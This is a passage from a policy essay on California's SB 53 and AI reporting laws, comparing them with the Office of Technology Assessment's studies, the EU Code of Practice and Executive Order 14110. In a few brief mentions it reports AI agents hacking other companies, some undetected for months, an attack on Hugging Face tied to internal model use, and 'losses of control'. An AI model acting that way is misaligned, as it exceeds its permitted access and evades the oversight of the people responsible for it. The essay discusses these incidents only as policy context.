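Studies of NEPA are the best evidence for disclosure laws, since they suggest that a law can improve projects without dictating the result. But those gains came with public drafts and a comparison of alternatives, and SB 53 requires neither. A small amendment requiring companies to publish any change to their frameworks before a release that relies on it could strengthen the case for the law. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to publish its interpretation of the Codex safeguards, with its reasons, while it could still add the safeguards.

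## Whether the reports inform lawmakers as technology assessment did

Even a company that publishes every change to its framework before a release tells the public only about its own models. An impact statement is just as narrow, since it serves one decision. Lawmakers need broader information because they write rules for every developer, including companies that do not exist yet.

The frost bacteria case shows what lawmakers can learn from a technology assessment but not from the review of a single experiment. In 1985 the appeals court faulted the National Institutes of Health for its review of one experiment on a potato field. Three years later the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Congress *Field-Testing Engineered Organisms*, which covered such releases in general. By then scientists had run some two dozen field tests in five countries and planned many more. The Christian Science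 Monitor reported that OTA warned regulators would be overwhelmed unless they concentrated their effort on the tests that most needed it.

### A study of DNA tests in criminal trials

In November 1987 a Florida conviction based on DNA evidence drew national attention, and crime laboratories across the country wanted to use the technique. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study it, and the office published *Genetic Witness* in 1990.

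The staff examined whether the tests were valid and reliable, how laboratories should control their quality, on what legal basis courts could admit the results, and how collecting genetic information would affect privacy. They surveyed state and local crime laboratories and visited others in seven states and the District of Columbia. Their advisory panel had 17 members with conflicting interests. Three worked for biotechnology companies, including two that sold DNA tests. Others included a prosecutor, a public defender, a judge, police scientists, the geneticist Eric Lander and Janlori Goldman of the American Civil Liberties Union.

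OTA concluded that the tests were valid and reliable when laboratories performed them properly. That answered the scientific question, but Congress still had to decide what to do. OTA therefore set out a range of options on each of five issues:

1. standards for DNA tests in criminal cases;
2. money for crime laboratories, training and research;
3. whether to build computer databanks of test results;
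4. how far to standardise the analysis, so that laboratories could pool their data;
5. privacy in collecting, using and storing samples and results.

The Office of Technology Assessment sent each finished study first to the committee that had asked for it. It then gave every member of Congress a summary and the public the full text, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*.

Congress dealt with all five issues in the DNA Identification Act of 1994. The act gave grants to state and local laboratories, had the FBI issue quality standards, authorised a national index of DNA profiles for laboratories that met those standards, and limited who could see the data. OTA cannot take sole credit, because the National Research Council published its own study in 1992 and the FBI was already developing a database. The Congressional Research Service's *DNA Identification* later listed a large backlog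 of samples, requests for tests after conviction, and privacy among the issues still open.

A company's assessment of its own DNA test would have helped establish how accurate the test was, but it would have been little use to a senator deciding whether to fund public laboratories or who should be able to search a national database.

### What California's legislators will receive

From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must write a yearly report on critical safety incidents for the legislature and the governor, according to the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA. The office must combine and anonymise the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor a similar report on whistleblower disclosures. The act does not require either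 office to recommend policy or put its report online, though reports to the legislature are normally public.

The first incident report may be nearly empty, since a senior official at the office has said that even OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. If it had, legislators might have read that one incident was linked to internal use and that nobody was hurt, but not the details that outside investigators uncovered.

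These reports also leave out the assessments. No California official has to compare the companies' transparency reports or combine the confidential summaries on internal use into an account of where the technology is going. The office and the Attorney General may send individual incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature after strongly considering the need for secrecy. That provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, so legislators have no clear way to obtain them.

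The Department of Technology's yearly advice is closer to what OTA did, because it tells legislators what they might change. When it advises on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, the department must consider international and federal thresholds and input from academics, companies and open-source developers. It must also consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could check this. This is sensible advice on who should have to write reports, but the department has no duty to tell the legislature what the reports contain.

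New York's and Illinois's yearly reports, due from 2028 and 2029, will add evidence but may also cause confusion. A developer that operates in all three states will have to report the same incident to each. If each state publishes anonymous totals, two incidents could appear as six, and readers could not identify the duplicates.

### What the EU collects

Measure 7.5 is the closest thing in the EU's Code of Practice to an early warning. Samwald and colleagues drafted it so that the AI Office would learn from a Model Report when a model changes the risk landscape for everyone. Their examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving models, architectures that need much less computing power, methods that make training easier to spread across many sites, and models whose written reasoning is harder for humans to follow.

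Legislators would want to know all of this. For example, a law that relies on spotting very large computing clusters may stop working if training can be spread across many small sites. But the information goes to the AI Office in confidence, and the Code does not require the office to combine the reports for the European Parliament. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report to the Parliament and the Council by August 2029, and every four years after that, on how the law is working, but it does not require the Commission to draw on Model Reports.

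The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the Act when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give facts and reasons. It concerns one model and can lead the Commission to use its enforcement powers. The panel can see a company's documents only if the Commission agrees to request them, and the Act does not require anyone to publish an alert.

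### The studies under Executive Order 14110

Under President Biden's order, companies reported to the Commerce Department in confidence, while agencies separately wrote studies of wider questions for the president. The Department of Homeland Security examined how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the Council of Economic Advisers studied the labour market, which the state laws don't cover.

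The study most like OTA's work concerned open weights, which anyone may download. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the benefits, the risks and the policy choices. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency within the department, received more than 300 comments and published its report in July 2024. It compared three approaches:

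- restrict the release of the weights of powerful models;
- monitor the risks continuously and build the capacity to respond;
- accept or promote openness.

The agency chose the second option. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that point or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Unlike OTA, the agency picked an option, and its report went to a president who supported its approach. But a member of Congress could have used the report much as members used *Genetic Witness*, because it treated open weights as a policy question and set out the arguments for each answer.

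The order's reporting requirement for companies could have supplied the evidence the agency wanted, but the next president revoked the order six months after the study appeared.

| Information | Who combines it | Public? | Policy options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, yearly | Anonymised totals go to the legislature and governor | None required |
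| California: whistleblower reports | Attorney General, yearly | Same | None required |
| California: definitions | Department of Technology, yearly | Report goes to the legislature | Yes, on three definitions |
| California: transparency reports | Nobody has to | Yes, one model at a time | No |
| California: internal-use summaries | Nobody has to | No | No |
| EU: Model Reports | AI Office, if it chooses | Summaries in some cases | None required |
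| EU: alerts | Scientific Panel, usually on one model | No duty to publish | No |
| Executive Order 14110: company reports | Commerce Department, if it chose | No | None required |
| Executive Order 14110: open weights study | One agency | Yes | Yes |

### Evidence for the next law

The Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 explains why it matters that no one combines the reports. Ziosi and colleagues see the act as a source of evidence for later laws. In their account, the state should trust companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies should then verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers should use the results to write better rules.

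They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, get fuller incident reports, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and could set off very rapid progress. They also argue that early decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years. Other governments, including the federal government, could learn from the results.

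The plan is sound if someone turns the documents the act produces into evidence, but the act does not assign that work to anyone.

California's first attempt to revise the law suggests that the plan is not yet working as intended. On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise on changing the state's AI safety laws. The order cited "revelations" that people had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons and that AI agents had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It did not mention anything learned from a report filed under SB 53.

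The agency had to examine the feasibility and likely effect of at least four changes:

1. placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers;
2. having such organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
3. requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models;
4. widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover the recent losses of control.

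The agency worked with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced their recommendations on November 18. They recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

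This study will probably affect the law sooner than *Genetic Witness* did. It reached the governor within two months, while a major OTA assessment took one to two years. But the governor commissioned it, and the announcement presents a programme to adopt. The four advisers have backgrounds in universities, government and technology. None of them represented a company that the rules would bind, whereas members of the DNA panel did. A legislator who doubts the shutdown power would have to look elsewhere for a fair account of the alternatives.

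SB 53 followed a study that the governor had requested, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). So in both years, lawmakers got their advice from a one-off group that the governor had convened.

### Bodies that already combine evidence

Three permanent or recurring efforts do this kind of work on AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest of the reports. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and a large international group of researchers summarises the published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. By design it makes no policy recommendations, so it gives legislators the science without setting out their policy options.

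In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had a science and technology assessment team since 2019. Like OTA, the team works mostly for congressional committees and sets out policy options, usually including no change. In a 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment, it reported that developers generally did not publish details of their energy and water use. It also found the risks to people hard to determine, partly because companies did not disclose key technical information.

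At the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, members of the Parliament choose the subjects and outside researchers write most of the studies, which often end with policy options.

None of the three has a right to the confidential reports that companies send to the AI Office and state officials. GAO comes closest because it has a general right to see federal agencies' records. It could ask for the results of the government's voluntary tests of AI models, but no federal agency now collects reports that developers must file.

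The connection is through people. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, a special adviser to the chair of the international report, also helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code. Scott Singer, the lead writer of the Carnegie study, worked on the international report too. These experts know what the confidential reports are supposed to contain, but that gives them no access to the reports.

### Could company reports feed a new OTA?

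A committee might want to know whether the law should require staged access for models that are very good at hacking. A body like OTA, with access to every developer's reports, could find out how many models had reached that level, which restrictions each company had tried, and how often attackers got round them. It could then set out the options for Congress, which might leave the decision to companies, require vetting for models above a certain ability, forbid downloadable weights for those models, or pay for hospitals and power companies to get access first. No company's report would cover all these options, since most concern other companies or public money.

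Secrecy is the obvious difficulty. A developer's account of how its safeguards fail could help an attacker, and its plans for the next six months would interest its rivals. Companies might also write less frankly if they expected politicians to read the reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a partial answer, arguing that many key details should stay confidential but that independent experts should review them and publish conclusions outsiders can rely on, as auditors do in other industries.

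OTA's founding act similarly let the agency's board subpoena witnesses and withhold findings from the public on the same grounds that federal law allows for government records, including trade secrets. Anonymity would be harder to keep for frontier AI than for crime laboratories because there are so few developers. If only one company has a model above a given level, the words "one developer" identify it. Some findings would have to go to committee members in private.

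Companies' reports can still inform lawmakers when their test methods differ. Suppose one company's model improved from 20 to 38 percent on its hacking test in a year, and another's went from 45 to 70 percent on a different test. An analyst could not rank the two models, but could tell a committee that both had improved sharply and that comparing them would require both companies to run the same test. OTA faced this problem with DNA testing, where procedures varied between laboratories, and made standardisation one of its five issues for Congress.

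The definitions are harder to reconcile than the tests. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and on how much their laws should cover. A body that combined European and American reports would have to count "systemic" and "catastrophic" risks separately for its totals to be meaningful.

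The objection about harms is the most serious. Because the laws define risk narrowly, a new office that worked mainly from company reports would know much about pathogens and hacking but little about jobs, fraud or lonely users. Legislators might then mistake the well-documented dangers for the important ones. OTA avoided this by collecting its own evidence. For *Genetic Witness*, it surveyed crime laboratories and interviewed people with legal and ethical concerns, and did not depend on the companies that sold the tests. A new office would need the money and authority to do the same.

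It would also need staff who are independent of the companies, and few such people are available. Since the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. OTA dealt with this by putting people with rival interests on the same panel and keeping responsibility for the conclusions itself.

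The open weights study took nine months, and the international report appears yearly with shorter updates in between. Speed matters because a study that takes two years would describe models that companies had already replaced. But policy questions last longer than models. Whether to restrict downloadable weights was an open question in 2024 and still is.

Company reports could give a revived Office of Technology Assessment evidence that the Government Accountability Office's analysts lacked in 2025, if the revived office had a legal right to see the reports and treated them as one source among several. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so it could revive it without a new statute, but it would need one to make developers file reports. California's legislature could start sooner by having the state's Office of Emergency Services, or an outside team with the same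 access, write a yearly analysis of all the assessments that office receives, with policy options.
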